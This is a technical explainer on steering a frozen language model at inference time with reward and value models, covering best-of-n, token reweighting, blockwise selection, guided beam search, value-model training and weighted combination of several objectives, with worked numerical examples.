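# Guiding a language model at inference time with several reward or value models: step-by-step selection and its costs

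## Reward models, value models and best-of-n sampling

Inference-time guidance methods change what a language model writes without retraining it. The language model generates several continuations, one or more separate models score them, and the software keeps the best. The methods differ mainly in how long each continuation is and what the scores mean.

A language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities, as Wang, Xu and colleagues explain in *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods.

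Developers can change a language model's output by retraining it, which changes its probabilities, or by leaving the probabilities alone and choosing among the texts it generates. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) describes the tradeoff. A retrained model needs no more compute to run than the original, but its training fixes the balance of aims, so changing that balance requires another training run. A selection method uses more compute on every request but lets the user change the aims from one request to the next. The frozen model that proposes text is called the base model (many papers call it the reference policy). The prefix is the prompt plus any of the response generated so far.

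### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses to the same prompt. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until the difference between its two scores predicts the choice. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that response 1 beats response 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

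That formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt does not change how well the reward model fits its training data, so a raw score of, say, 3.2 has no fixed meaning. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) therefore conclude in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that raw scores are not comparable across prompts, language models or reward models. This becomes a practical problem when someone adds the scores of two reward models.

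### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling:

1. Draw n complete responses to the prompt from the base model, independently of one another.
2. Score each with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score and throw away the rest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in a shed, and the language model samples n = 4 responses. Two reward models score each response out of 10, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.

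| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pour petrol into the nest | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| B: wait for dusk, then use shop-bought foam from a distance | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| C: ring a pest controller | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| D: a ramble about wasp species | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, B wins. With 90% of the weight on helpfulness, A wins with 8.4 against 7.1 for B, and with 90% on harmlessness, C wins with 8.5 against 7.9 for B. If the same harmlessness scores were given on a scale from 0 to 1, equal weights would give A 4.65 and B 3.9. A, the petrol answer, would then win because of the change in units, even though the responses and the user's wishes were the same.

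Some choices do not depend on the weights. Among A, B and D, B scores higher than D on both objectives, so D loses to B under any sensible weighting. Moving from A to B gains five points of harmlessness but loses two of helpfulness. Of these three points, A and B form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes from which one objective can improve only if another gets worse. C would also be on the front if we included it. A good method for several objectives should reach the front, and the user can then decide where on it to stop.

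Larger n gives better scores, with diminishing returns. Jacobson and colleagues replace a response's raw reward with its rank, the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores. If no scores tie, the rank of a random response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the best of n draws has an expected rank of n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4, 89% for n = 8 and 94% for n = 16. Going from 4 to 8 adds nine percentage points for four more draws, while going from 8 to 16 adds five points for eight more. Because these ranks are based on the scorer's ordering, they reflect real quality only as far as the scorer can be trusted.

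### What choosing earlier could add

Best-of-n generates every response in full before scoring any of them. If response A recommends petrol in its first sentence, the base model still generates the remaining paragraphs. Blockwise selection and token reweighting instead intervene during generation. Blockwise selection samples several short continuations, keeps the one with the best score and carries on from there. Token reweighting shifts the probabilities of individual tokens. Both methods waste a few tokens on a bad opening instead of a few hundred, and use the remaining samples to continue an opening that has already passed a test.

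Selecting among K blocks at each step does not necessarily reduce total computation. Mudgal and colleagues point out that its throughput is about the same as that of best-of-n with n = K, since the base model decodes K texts in parallel in both cases. They expect blockwise selection to reach the same reward with fewer candidates. They also expect a shorter wait, because the software can send the user the first block as soon as it has chosen it. The wait is considerably shorter for a text as long as an essay.

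*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first of these with a request for a pep talk to a teenager who feels worthless and wants to quit school. The example allows twelve candidate blocks in total for a four-block response. With three candidates per block, the search selects an opening that begins "School feels useless now", and the rest of the response has to follow from it. With six candidates for the first block and fewer for later ones, the search finds "I'm proud you spoke up", which has a higher score and leads to a stronger response. This is a single example chosen to make the point, but the mechanism is plausible because every later block is conditional on the first.

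If the scorer gives a good opening a low score in the first step, that opening is also permanently lost, so the method needs a scorer that works on unfinished text.

### Scoring an unfinished response

Scoring a half-written answer as though it were finished can lead a selection method to discard a start that usually ends well. Suppose the answer to the wasp question so far is "Pouring petrol into the nest will kill the wasps, but". Scored as a finished answer, it might get 2 out of 10, because it appears to recommend petrol and stops in mid-sentence. Suppose also that nine times in ten the base model continues with a warning about fire and a safer method, and those finished responses score 8, while one time in ten it explains how much petrol to use and the response scores 1. The average score from this prefix is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3.

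The fault lies in the usual training loss for reward models, which uses only the score at the last token of a finished response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained this way may assign any value to a prefix. Their extreme case is a scorer that fits the training data perfectly but outputs zero at every position except the last, so it gives no guidance until the final token.

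In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested reward models built from seven open networks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on both complete and partial responses. Given two complete responses, the standard reward models ranked the preferred one first in 84 to 94% of pairs. Given only the first half of each response, they did so in 48 to 60% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The first halves do contain enough information for a better ranking, because the largest network reached 88.9% on them when it was trained so that its intermediate outputs also predict the final score. This training did not reduce its accuracy on complete responses.

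*TreeBoN* (2024) also tracked a standard reward model's scores sentence by sentence on 100 prompts and found that they fluctuated, so a low partial score can still precede a high final one. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), which studies models that describe images, reports that a prefix ending in the middle of a word can score below a worse prefix that ends cleanly. By contrast, Quamar and colleagues report that partial and complete scores correlate positively in their set-up, and they use fixed-size blocks for that reason. Some correlation is to be expected as the prefix grows, because it comes to contain most of the response. The correlation would be most useful at the first block, where there is the least text to score.

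### Value models and process reward models

A value model is the direct remedy. It takes a prefix and predicts the reward that the finished response will get, averaged over the ways in which the base model might continue:

V(prefix) = E[ r(finished response) | prefix, base model continues ]

In the wasp example, the value model should return about 7.3. Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to train such a model. In the first, the base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the value model learns to predict each response's score from every prefix of it. In the second, the value model learns to match its prediction at each position before the last to the average of its predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens. It learns from the actual reward only at the last position.

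The expectation depends on which model generates the rest of the response. The formula assumes the unguided base model, but in use the guidance continues after the current step, so V forecasts the outcome if guidance stopped here. V also measures how well the response is likely to turn out, which is not quite the same as the quality of the text so far. Nikulkov gives an example in which the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response has 10 where 8 belongs. The retrained model's score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow. The standard reward model's scores on the same response are noise until near the end.

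Process reward models come from work on mathematical reasoning and score one step of a solution, or a partial solution, instead of the whole. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the name covers two different quantities. Some process reward models estimate the probability that the solution will reach the right answer from its current point, which is how *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines its scores. If a right final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, that probability is the expected reward, so these models are value models. Other process reward models estimate whether the latest step is correct. The two estimates can differ because a step such as "Let x be the number of apples" can be correct but irrelevant to the problem, so it doesn't improve the chance of solving it.

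Scorer, from here on, means any reward, value or process reward model that ranks candidates.

### Staying near the base model

In practice, people want guidance to raise the score while keeping the text close to what the base model would have produced, so they don't apply it as strongly as possible. They measure the distance from the base model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response from the guided system, the probability that the guided system gives it is divided by the probability that the base model gives it, and the natural logarithm is taken. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the guided system's responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If guidance rules out half of the base model's output, by probability, and doubles the probability of everything in the other half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

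One reason to keep divergence from the base model small is that the model's fluency and general competence are properties of its distribution, and Mudgal and colleagues expect a large departure to damage abilities that the scorer does not measure. The other reason is over-optimisation. Harder selection increasingly favours responses whose scores are too high by mistake, until a higher score no longer reflects higher quality. Mudgal and colleagues keep their experiments below a divergence of 10, beyond which they cite signs of overfitting. Best-of-n stays well below that limit at n = 4, with a divergence of at most about 0.64 nats.

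### Two reasons for several scorers

The wasp example shows the first reason, which is that the user has more than one objective and each needs a scorer. The image-description work cited above uses one reward model to penalise mentions of objects that are not in the picture and another to reward mentions of objects that are. A cautious caption scores well on the first and badly on the second, and the user sets the weight between them when making the request.

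The second reason to use several scorers is that any single one may be unreliable. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that best-of-n selects a response if its score is abnormally high. Several scorers for the same objective are less likely to all make the same mistake about a response, at least if their errors are not too similar.

Both cases can use the same weighted sum of scores, but disagreement between scorers means something different in each. If two harmlessness scorers disagree about the petrol, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a helpfulness scorer and a harmlessness scorer that disagree about it may both be right, leaving the user to settle the trade-off.

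### Origins

Yang and Klein (2021) gave the approach its modern form in *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation). They trained a small classifier to estimate, from a prefix, the probability that the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by this estimate and rescaling them gives the distribution of text that has the attribute.

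Yang and Klein first tested their method on completing Shakespeare's couplets. Each completion had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme and end a sentence, so they trained a predictor for each property and added the log-probabilities, which is valid if the properties are roughly independent. With GPT-2 Medium as the base model, 44% of 154 completions met all the conditions, compared with none for the unguided model and 21% for a fine-tuned one. Grammaticality, as another model estimated it, fell from 0.52 to 0.44. In one completion that had to rhyme with "fear", the system produced "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. A model that scores only finished lines cannot guide earlier word choices in this way.

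*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a graded reward, predicted at every prefix. Mudgal and colleagues then treated the prefix scorer as a value function, as in reinforcement learning, and extended it from single tokens to blocks of tokens. They also combined two scorers, one for helpfulness and harmlessness together and one for length.

### Notation

Papers in this field use conflicting letters (the block length B below is M in *Controlled Decoding*). The following symbols apply throughout.

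| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | whole responses sampled in best-of-n |
| K | candidates sampled per step |
| B | tokens per block |
| W | prefixes carried forward from step to step |
| M | number of scorers |
| L | tokens per response |
| w | vector of weights on the objectives |
| β | strength of guidance; a larger β allows more departure from the base model |

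## How candidates are generated, scored and kept at each step

With one scorer, an exact formula gives the best balance between a high reward and a small departure from the base model by setting how far to raise or lower each token's probability. Token reweighting applies this formula directly. Blockwise selection and guided beam search use a simpler rule, sampling some candidates and keeping the best.

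### The guided distribution for one scorer

Suppose the software has a prefix and must choose the next token, z. Let p(z) be the base model's probability for z, V(z) the value of the prefix with z appended, and π(z) the probability that the guided system will give to z. The best π is the one that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(z) V(z) − (1/β) Σ π(z) ln( π(z) / p(z) )

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence from the base model at this token, weighted by 1/β, so a larger β reduces the penalty for diverging.

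The probabilities must add up to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier κ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(z) to zero gives

V(z) − (1/β) [ ln( π(z) / p(z) ) + 1 ] − κ = 0

Rearranged, this makes π(z) equal to p(z) × exp(βV(z)) times a constant that is the same for every token. The constant has to bring the total to 1, so

π(z) = p(z) exp(βV(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(βV(z′))

Mudgal and colleagues prove that this solution is unique.

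Suppose the response to the wasp question so far is "The best way to deal with the nest is to". The base model has three plausible next tokens, and β is 2.

| Next token | Base probability | Value | Base probability × exp(2 × value) | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.746 | 0.27 |
| wait | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.486 | 0.54 |
| call | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.20 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.776, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. Guidance raises the expected value from 0.44 to 0.58 at a divergence of 0.14 nats. Always choosing "wait" would raise it to 0.8, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. After a penalty of 0.5 per nat, the net score is 0.20 for always choosing "wait", 0.51 for the guided distribution and 0.44 for the unguided base model. At this β, always taking the best token is therefore worse than no guidance.

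Only differences between values matter here. Adding 5 to all three would multiply every entry in the fourth column by the same factor, which the division would remove. Doubling every value, however, has the same effect as doubling β, so a suitable β depends on the scale of the scorer's values. In *MAVIS*, a method that steers a frozen language model with small value models, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ended up with single-objective settings of β ranging from 1 for one helpfulness scorer to 40 for a humour scorer.

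The same algebra works for whole responses. If y is a complete response with reward r(y), the best distribution is proportional to p(y) exp(βr(y)). Computing it directly is infeasible because normalizing it requires a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ responses of only ten tokens. Working token by token limits each sum to the vocabulary, but it requires a value for each unfinished response, and the quality of the result depends on how accurate those values are.

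### Token reweighting

Even one vocabulary is a lot of tokens to score at every position. Carleton and colleagues therefore score only the likeliest ones, a shortcut known as top-k. Their decoding procedure for one objective is as follows:

1. Run the base model on the prefix and take the K most probable next tokens.
2. Append each of these tokens to the prefix in turn, and run the value model on each result.
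3. Multiply each token's base probability by exp(β × value), then divide by the total so that the K results add up to 1.
4. Draw one token at random from the new probabilities and append it to the prefix.
5. Repeat until the draw produces the end-of-text marker or the response reaches its length limit.

Carleton and colleagues set K to 40 in all their experiments, and every token outside the top 40 gets a probability of zero. If K is too small, the list may leave out every good token at a position where the base model gives them low probability. Raising K too far lets in tokens that rarely appeared in the value model's training data, and the model may greatly overestimate the value of one of them. The exponential amplifies such errors, so at β = 10, overestimating a value by 0.5 multiplies the token's weight by about 148. They also report that a smaller K sometimes raised the average reward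 but significantly increased KL divergence.

The value model could instead output a value for every token in the vocabulary at once, which takes one scorer call per position rather than K. Mudgal and colleagues describe token-level guidance this way. Carleton and colleagues suspect that such a model is much harder to train on limited data, since each training response shows what followed from only one of the thousands of possible tokens at each position.

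Token reweighting makes bad tokens less frequent but does not rule them out, because the last step is a random draw. In the wasp example, 27% of responses would still continue with "burn".

### Blockwise selection

Mudgal and colleagues also use their value model on blocks of tokens. Here the scores decide which block survives, and the base model's probabilities stay as they are:

1. Sample K continuations of B tokens each from the base model, independently of one another.
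2. Append each continuation to the prefix and run the value model on the result.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest value and discard the others.
4. Repeat from the longer prefix until the chosen continuation contains the end-of-text marker.

This procedure picks the highest-scoring candidate, whereas token reweighting samples each token. Its output still varies from run to run because the candidates are generated randomly. It has no β, so the strength of guidance depends on K, the number of candidates, and on how many times the procedure chooses among them.

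The two rules are easy to compare when a block is one token long. Suppose the software draws K = 4 tokens from the base probabilities in the wasp example. "Wait" has the highest value, so it is selected whenever it is drawn at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. "Call" is selected if it is drawn and "wait" is not, which has a probability of 18%. "Burn" is selected only if all four draws produce it, which has a probability of 6%. The resulting distribution diverges from the base model by 0.56 nats, four times as much as reweighting with β = 2.

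Selection uses only the ranking of the candidates. If the three values were 0.200, 0.210 and 0.205 instead of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, selection would still choose "wait" 76% of the time, whereas reweighting would leave the base probabilities almost unchanged, with "wait" at about 30%. Bad scaling in a scorer therefore does not affect selection, but a trivial difference between values, which may be noise, affects it as much as a large one.

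Mudgal and colleagues note that blockwise selection does not aim at the exact optimum for whole responses. They justify it empirically. Best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off between reward and divergence than methods that do aim at that optimum, and they wanted the same benefit when selecting shorter stretches of text.

Quamar and colleagues connect the two rules. They use rejection sampling to sample approximately from a guided distribution over blocks, which has the same exponential form as above. The software draws a block from the base model and accepts it with a probability that rises with its reward. It repeats this until it accepts a block or reaches a fixed limit on draws, in which case it takes the best block drawn. As β grows, the acceptance probability falls towards zero, so the software reaches the limit every time and takes the best of a fixed number of blocks, which is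 blockwise selection.

K can vary between blocks. Quamar and colleagues fix the total number of candidate blocks for the response and divide it among the blocks by a schedule. Under their decay schedule, the number of candidates shrinks by a constant factor from each block to the next, and their growth schedule does the reverse. The pep-talk example above follows the decay schedule. Quamar and colleagues expect the best schedule to depend on the task, since a plot twist in a story or the final return statement in a program may matter more than the opening.

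### Guided beam search

Blockwise selection keeps one prefix, so a wrong choice is final. All its candidates at a given step also share that prefix, which limits their variety. Guided beam search carries W prefixes forward:

1. Start with W copies of the prompt as the current prefixes.
2. For each unfinished prefix, sample K continuations of B tokens from the base model.
3. Score all W × K extended prefixes.
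4. Keep W of them, by one of the two rules below.
5. Repeat until all W responses are complete, then choose one of them as the output.

A per-prefix rule keeps the best of each prefix's K continuations. A pooled rule ranks all W × K candidates together and keeps the W with the highest scores, regardless of prefix.

Suppose W = 2 and K = 2. The prefix "Wait until dusk" has continuations with scores of 0.80 and 0.78, and the prefix "Call a pest controller" has continuations with scores of 0.55 and 0.50. The per-prefix rule keeps the continuations with scores of 0.80 and 0.55, one from each prefix. The pooled rule keeps the two highest scores, 0.80 and 0.78, so no continuation of "Call a pest controller" remains.

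Pooling gives the whole budget to the prefix that looks best, which is right if scores are comparable across prefixes. But if the scorer overrates anything that begins with "Wait" by 0.3, the true scores of the two continuations of that prefix are 0.50 and 0.48, and pooling has discarded the better prefix. The error doesn't affect the per-prefix rule's choice at each step, because it adds the same 0.3 to both continuations of a prefix. It can still lead to a worse choice at the end, when the software chooses among the W finished responses.

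Scores from a value model are comparable in principle, since they all predict the final reward. A standard reward model's scores on unfinished text are not guaranteed to be comparable, as Rashid and colleagues prove. A process reward model that scores only the latest step is also unsuitable for pooling, because a solution with an error three steps back and sensible steps since would tie with one that has no errors.

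Quamar and colleagues set out the pooled rule. Under this rule, each surviving prefix gets K continuations, and the best K of all the candidates survive. At the first block, the single prompt yields only K candidates, so all of them survive and selection starts at the second block.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe both rules in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In their algorithm listing, the search keeps the best continuation of each prefix, while in their main text it keeps the highest-scoring prefixes overall. Their experiments suggest that they pooled the candidates. They report that, at large budgets, dividing the budget among several separate searches and combining the answers at the end does better than a single search. Under the per-prefix rule, this division would change nothing, because prefixes are not compared with each other until the end,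 so a search with W prefixes would already be W independent runs of blockwise selection.

At the last step, the software can return the finished response with the highest score, as in best-of-n. For problems with a definite answer, Wang and colleagues prefer a weighted majority vote. The software groups the responses by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns a response from the group with the highest total. It can therefore choose an answer that several searches reached over one with a single very high score.

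| Procedure | Candidates at each step | How the software chooses | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token reweighting | the K most probable next tokens | random draw from the reweighted probabilities | β |
| Blockwise selection | K sampled blocks | highest score | K and the number of blocks |
| Guided beam search | K sampled blocks for each of W prefixes | highest score per prefix, or the W highest overall | K, W and the number of blocks |

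### Block length

The block length B sets how often the software chooses among candidates. When B = L, it chooses once, among K complete responses, which is best-of-n with n = K. When B = 1, it chooses at every token. This is token-level control, but it takes the best of a few sampled tokens instead of applying the exponential formula.

A good scorer is much more useful for choosing among short blocks than among whole responses. Suppose a response has eight parts, the base model gets each part right half the time, independently, and the response is good only if all eight are right. A single sample is good one time in 256, so best-of-n with n = 4 finds a good response about 1.6% of the time. If the software instead chooses from four candidates for each part, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four is right. With a perfect scorer, all eight parts are then right about 60% of the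 time.

If the scorer picks a wrong part 20% of the time when a right one is available, the 60% falls to 10%, which is still better than 1.6%. Short blocks also give the scorer less information. Two three-token continuations may not differ in any way that affects the final reward, in which case the difference between their scores is mostly error. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument against token-level guidance, because an imperfect value model can make a mistake at every token and each mistake affects the text after it.

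They tested block lengths from 16 tokens up to the response limit of 16,384 tokens, guiding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. Blocks of 4,096 tokens gave the highest accuracy at all three computing budgets, and accuracy declined with shorter blocks. At that length, the software makes at most four choices per response. Most chat replies are shorter than 4,096 tokens, so this block length does not carry over to ordinary conversation, but the experiment shows that more frequent guidance can reduce accuracy.

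Shorter blocks also move the output further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence of blockwise selection by multiplying the best-of-n bound by the number of blocks:

KL ≤ (ln K − (K − 1)/K) × ⌈L/B⌉

where ⌈L/B⌉ is L/B rounded up. For K = 4 and a response of 256 tokens, the bound is 0.64 nats with one block, 5.1 nats with blocks of 32 tokens and 163 nats with blocks of one token. The true divergence may be far lower, particularly with one-token blocks, where several of the four candidates are often the same token. The same K can nevertheless mean gentle guidance at one block length and severe guidance at another.

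### Training the value model

The first of the two training methods described earlier, in which every prefix of a response has the response's final reward as its target, comes from FUDGE, Yang and Klein's system. Mudgal and colleagues write its loss for one response as

½ Σₜ ( V(prefixₜ) − r )²

where prefixₜ is the prompt plus the first t tokens, and r is the reward of the finished response.

The target is right on average, although each final reward also depends on text that comes after the prefix. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the mean, so for the earlier prefix about pouring petrol, the loss is smallest when V is 7.3. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on this loss converges to a stationary point of the ideal loss, in which every target is the true expected reward. This holds only if the responses come from the base model.

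A long prefix usually occurs only once in the training data, with one reward attached, so the value model has to average over similar prefixes. Carleton and colleagues consider these single-response targets too noisy, especially near the start of a response, where many outcomes are still possible. The second method described earlier, which trains each prediction to match the value model's own predictions one token later, reduces the noise. Mudgal and colleagues add that this method can learn from responses that the base model did not write. Carleton and colleagues object that it introduces bias, because the targets contain the value model's errors, and that it can make training unstable.

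Carleton and colleagues use branching rollouts instead. A rollout is a continuation that a language model writes from a given point to the end of the response. For each prompt, they sample four openings of random length, extend each in two ways, and keep branching in two until the tree has five layers. A full tree contains 64 complete responses. The reward model scores each complete response, and each unfinished text gets the average value of its immediate extensions. For example, if an opening has two extensions, one leading to responses with rewards of 8 and 6 and the other to responses with rewards of 4 and 2, the extensions get values of 7 and 3, and the opening gets 5. The value model learns to predict these averages. Complete responses make up about half of the texts in a full tree, so they usually drop half of these responses at random to keep the easy cases from dominating the value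 model's training.

Wang and colleagues branch only once, and use different models for the two parts of the response. For each mathematics problem, they collected 14 solutions from four reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut each solution at four random points, and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write a new ending from each cut. This gave 56 endings per problem, and about 2.5 million in total after they dropped problems on which every ending failed. Using several models makes the beginnings more varied and includes some that the smallest model would rarely write. Because one model writes all the endings, the training target is well defined as the chance that this model will finish correctly. For each prefix, their value model predicts whether the finished response will be correct, incorrect or too long, and the probability it assigns to "correct" is the value.

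A scorer can also learn from human labels on the individual steps of a solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict two probabilities at each step: the chance that the step breaks a sound argument, and the chance that it repairs an unsound one. If the argument so far is sound with probability 0.9, and the next step has a 0.2 chance of breaking it and a 0.1 chance of repairing it, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Step labels directly train the probability that the argument so far is sound. When only the final answer has a label, that label trains the last probability and, through it, the predictions for all the steps that led there, so cheap labels on final answers can supplement expensive labels on steps.

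The resulting score measures the argument as it stands and, unlike a value, does not account for the chance that the base model will later correct a mistake.

### Good continuations that the base model rarely writes

Carleton and colleagues point out that a value model trained on the base model's own responses scores each prefix as if guidance stopped after the current step, so it undervalues prefixes whose best continuations are rare under the base model.

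Suppose a response to the wasp question can open in two ways, and rewards range from 0 to 1. After "Call a pest controller", the base model always finishes with a response that earns 0.5. After "First, identify the species", it rambles 90% of the time, for a reward of 0.3, and gives advice tailored to the species 10% of the time, for a reward of 1. The second opening averages 0.37, so a value model trained on base-model responses scores the first opening higher.

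If guidance continues with β = 10 and a single later token decides between rambling and tailored advice, the exponential formula gives the tailored advice a probability of about 99%. The expected reward after "First, identify the species" is therefore 0.99. Reaching that probability takes 2.24 nats of divergence, and subtracting a penalty of 0.1 per nat gives a net value of 0.77. This is well above 0.5, so the value model has ranked the two openings in the wrong order. With weaker guidance, its ranking may be correct. At β = 2, the net value is 0.43, and the pest controller is the better choice.

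The correct value when guidance continues has a formula of its own. It follows from the distribution over whole responses, by adding up p(y) exp(βr(y)) over all the ways of finishing a prefix:

V*(prefix) = (1/β) ln E[ exp(β × r(finished response)) | prefix, base model continues ]

Because of the exponential, a few very good endings can outweigh many mediocre ones. The formula approaches the ordinary average for small β and the best reward the base model could reach for large β. Reweighting tokens with V* instead of V exactly reproduces the ideal distribution over whole responses.

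One could estimate V* from the base model's responses by learning the whole distribution of rewards from each prefix. Carleton and colleagues argue that this needs a lot of data, because the sample must include the rare endings that dominate the formula. If a good ending occurs once in a thousand responses, a tree of 64 responses has about a 6% chance of containing one.

Their answer is to retrain the value model on guided responses:

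1. Collect trees of responses from the base model and train a value model on them.
2. Collect new trees by token reweighting with that value model.
3. Continue training the same value model on the new trees.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, usually with a higher β.

In the first round of the example, the value model learns to score tailored advice above rambling late in the response. Guided responses then contain far more tailored advice, so the average for "First, identify the species" rises in the second round. For helpfulness with a 7-billion-parameter base model, Carleton and colleagues trained for four rounds and raised β from 6 to 10. Harmlessness took three rounds and humour two.

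Retraining can only build on endings found in earlier rounds. If no response in the first set of trees contains tailored advice, nothing in the data raises the value of the token that leads to it. The method suits cases where good endings occur occasionally, or where each part of a good ending earns some reward by itself.

The training targets may also subtract a penalty for divergence from the base model. In the exact theory this penalty is 1/β per nat, which gives 0.77 in the example, while no penalty gives 0.99. Carleton and colleagues used a smaller penalty than the theoretical one in all their final rounds. Their final helpfulness model for the 7-billion-parameter base model was trained with a penalty of 0.02 per nat and run at β = 10, for which the theoretical penalty is 0.1. Its values therefore lean towards high-reward text that the base model seldom writes. Carleton and colleagues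 treat the penalty as an optional way to hold the total divergence to a chosen level.

The proof that repeated rounds never lower the value of the guided system assumes exact values for every prefix, which a trained model cannot provide. In the experiments, rounds were added until the guided system beat the rival methods on the test prompts at a similar or lower divergence, which biases later comparisons on those prompts in the method's favour.

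Retraining also makes a value model more specialised. A retrained helpfulness model predicts what will happen if guidance towards helpfulness continues at about the same strength, so its predictions are less accurate when the user lowers β or gives some of the weight to harmlessness.

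## Combining scores for different objectives

With one scorer, the software can rank candidates by a single number. With M scorers, each candidate has M numbers, and the software needs a rule that turns them into one choice. Take three candidate responses to the same prompt, with invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
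| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

Equal weights pick A, which has the highest average. A rule that maximizes the lower of the two scores picks B. If the user wants the most helpful candidate with a harmlessness of at least 0.65, only C qualifies. No candidate beats another on both scores, so all three are on the Pareto front, and the right rule can't be determined from the scores alone. It depends on how much harmlessness the user would give up for more help, and whether they require a minimum level of harmlessness.

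### Putting scores on one scale

Scorers rarely use the same units, and in the wasp example a change of units alone made the petrol answer win. The mismatch can be large. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) used a harmlessness scorer that ranged from −36 to 0. If it were combined with a helpfulness scorer that ranged from 0 to 1, with equal weights, one point of harmlessness, a thirty-sixth of its range, would count as much as the whole range of helpfulness.

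The usual way to make scores for different objectives comparable is to standardise them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) did this in an experiment with five objectives in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. They scored the base model's responses to the training prompts, then subtracted each objective's mean and divided by its standard deviation. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the base model's average for that objective.

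Standardising gives the objectives the same spread, but that doesn't make them equally important. Suppose nearly all the base model's responses are harmless, so that harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, while helpfulness scores have one of 0.2. After standardising, a harmlessness gap of 0.02, which no reader would notice, counts as much as a helpfulness gap of 0.2. The mean and standard deviation are also calculated across all prompts, so on a hard prompt every candidate may look bad on one objective.

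The rules differ in how comparable the scores must be. A weighted sum needs comparable units but no common zero, because only the differences between candidates affect the choice. The highest-minimum rule needs both comparable units and a common zero. If every harmlessness score in the table went up by 5, helpfulness would always be the lower score, and the rule would select A instead of B. A simple threshold needs no common scale, because it compares each score only with its own cut-off.

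### Weighted sums

The most common rule multiplies each value by the user's weight for that objective and adds up the results. In token reweighting, the sum takes the place of the single value:

π(z) = p(z) exp( β Σ wₘ Vₘ(z) ) / total

where Vₘ(z) is objective m's value for the prefix with z appended, and "total" makes the probabilities add up to 1. Carleton and colleagues use this formula in MAVIS, with one small value model per objective and weights that arrive with the request. They describe GenARM, an earlier method, as doing much the same with one token-level reward model per objective. In blockwise selection, the software would keep the block with the highest weighted sum.

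A weighted sum is practical because developers can train each scorer separately without knowing what weights users will choose, and can add an objective by training one new scorer without changing the others. It is also exact for ordinary value models, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. If each model correctly predicts its own expected reward, the weighted sum of their predictions is the correct expected value of the combined reward.

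The weakness of a weighted sum is that a large enough gain on one objective can offset any loss on another. With equal weights, a fall in harmlessness from 0.3 to 0 lowers the total as much as a fall from 1 to 0.7, although the user may care far more about the first. Chehade and colleagues add that suitable weights are hard to determine when objectives conflict.

Some good compromises are also out of reach whatever the weights. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. The weighted sums for the three candidates are

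A: 0.3 + 0.6w  
B: 0.5 + 0.1w  
C: 0.7 − 0.3w

B beats A only if w is below 0.4, and beats C only if w is above 0.5. No weight meets both conditions, so B never has the highest weighted sum.

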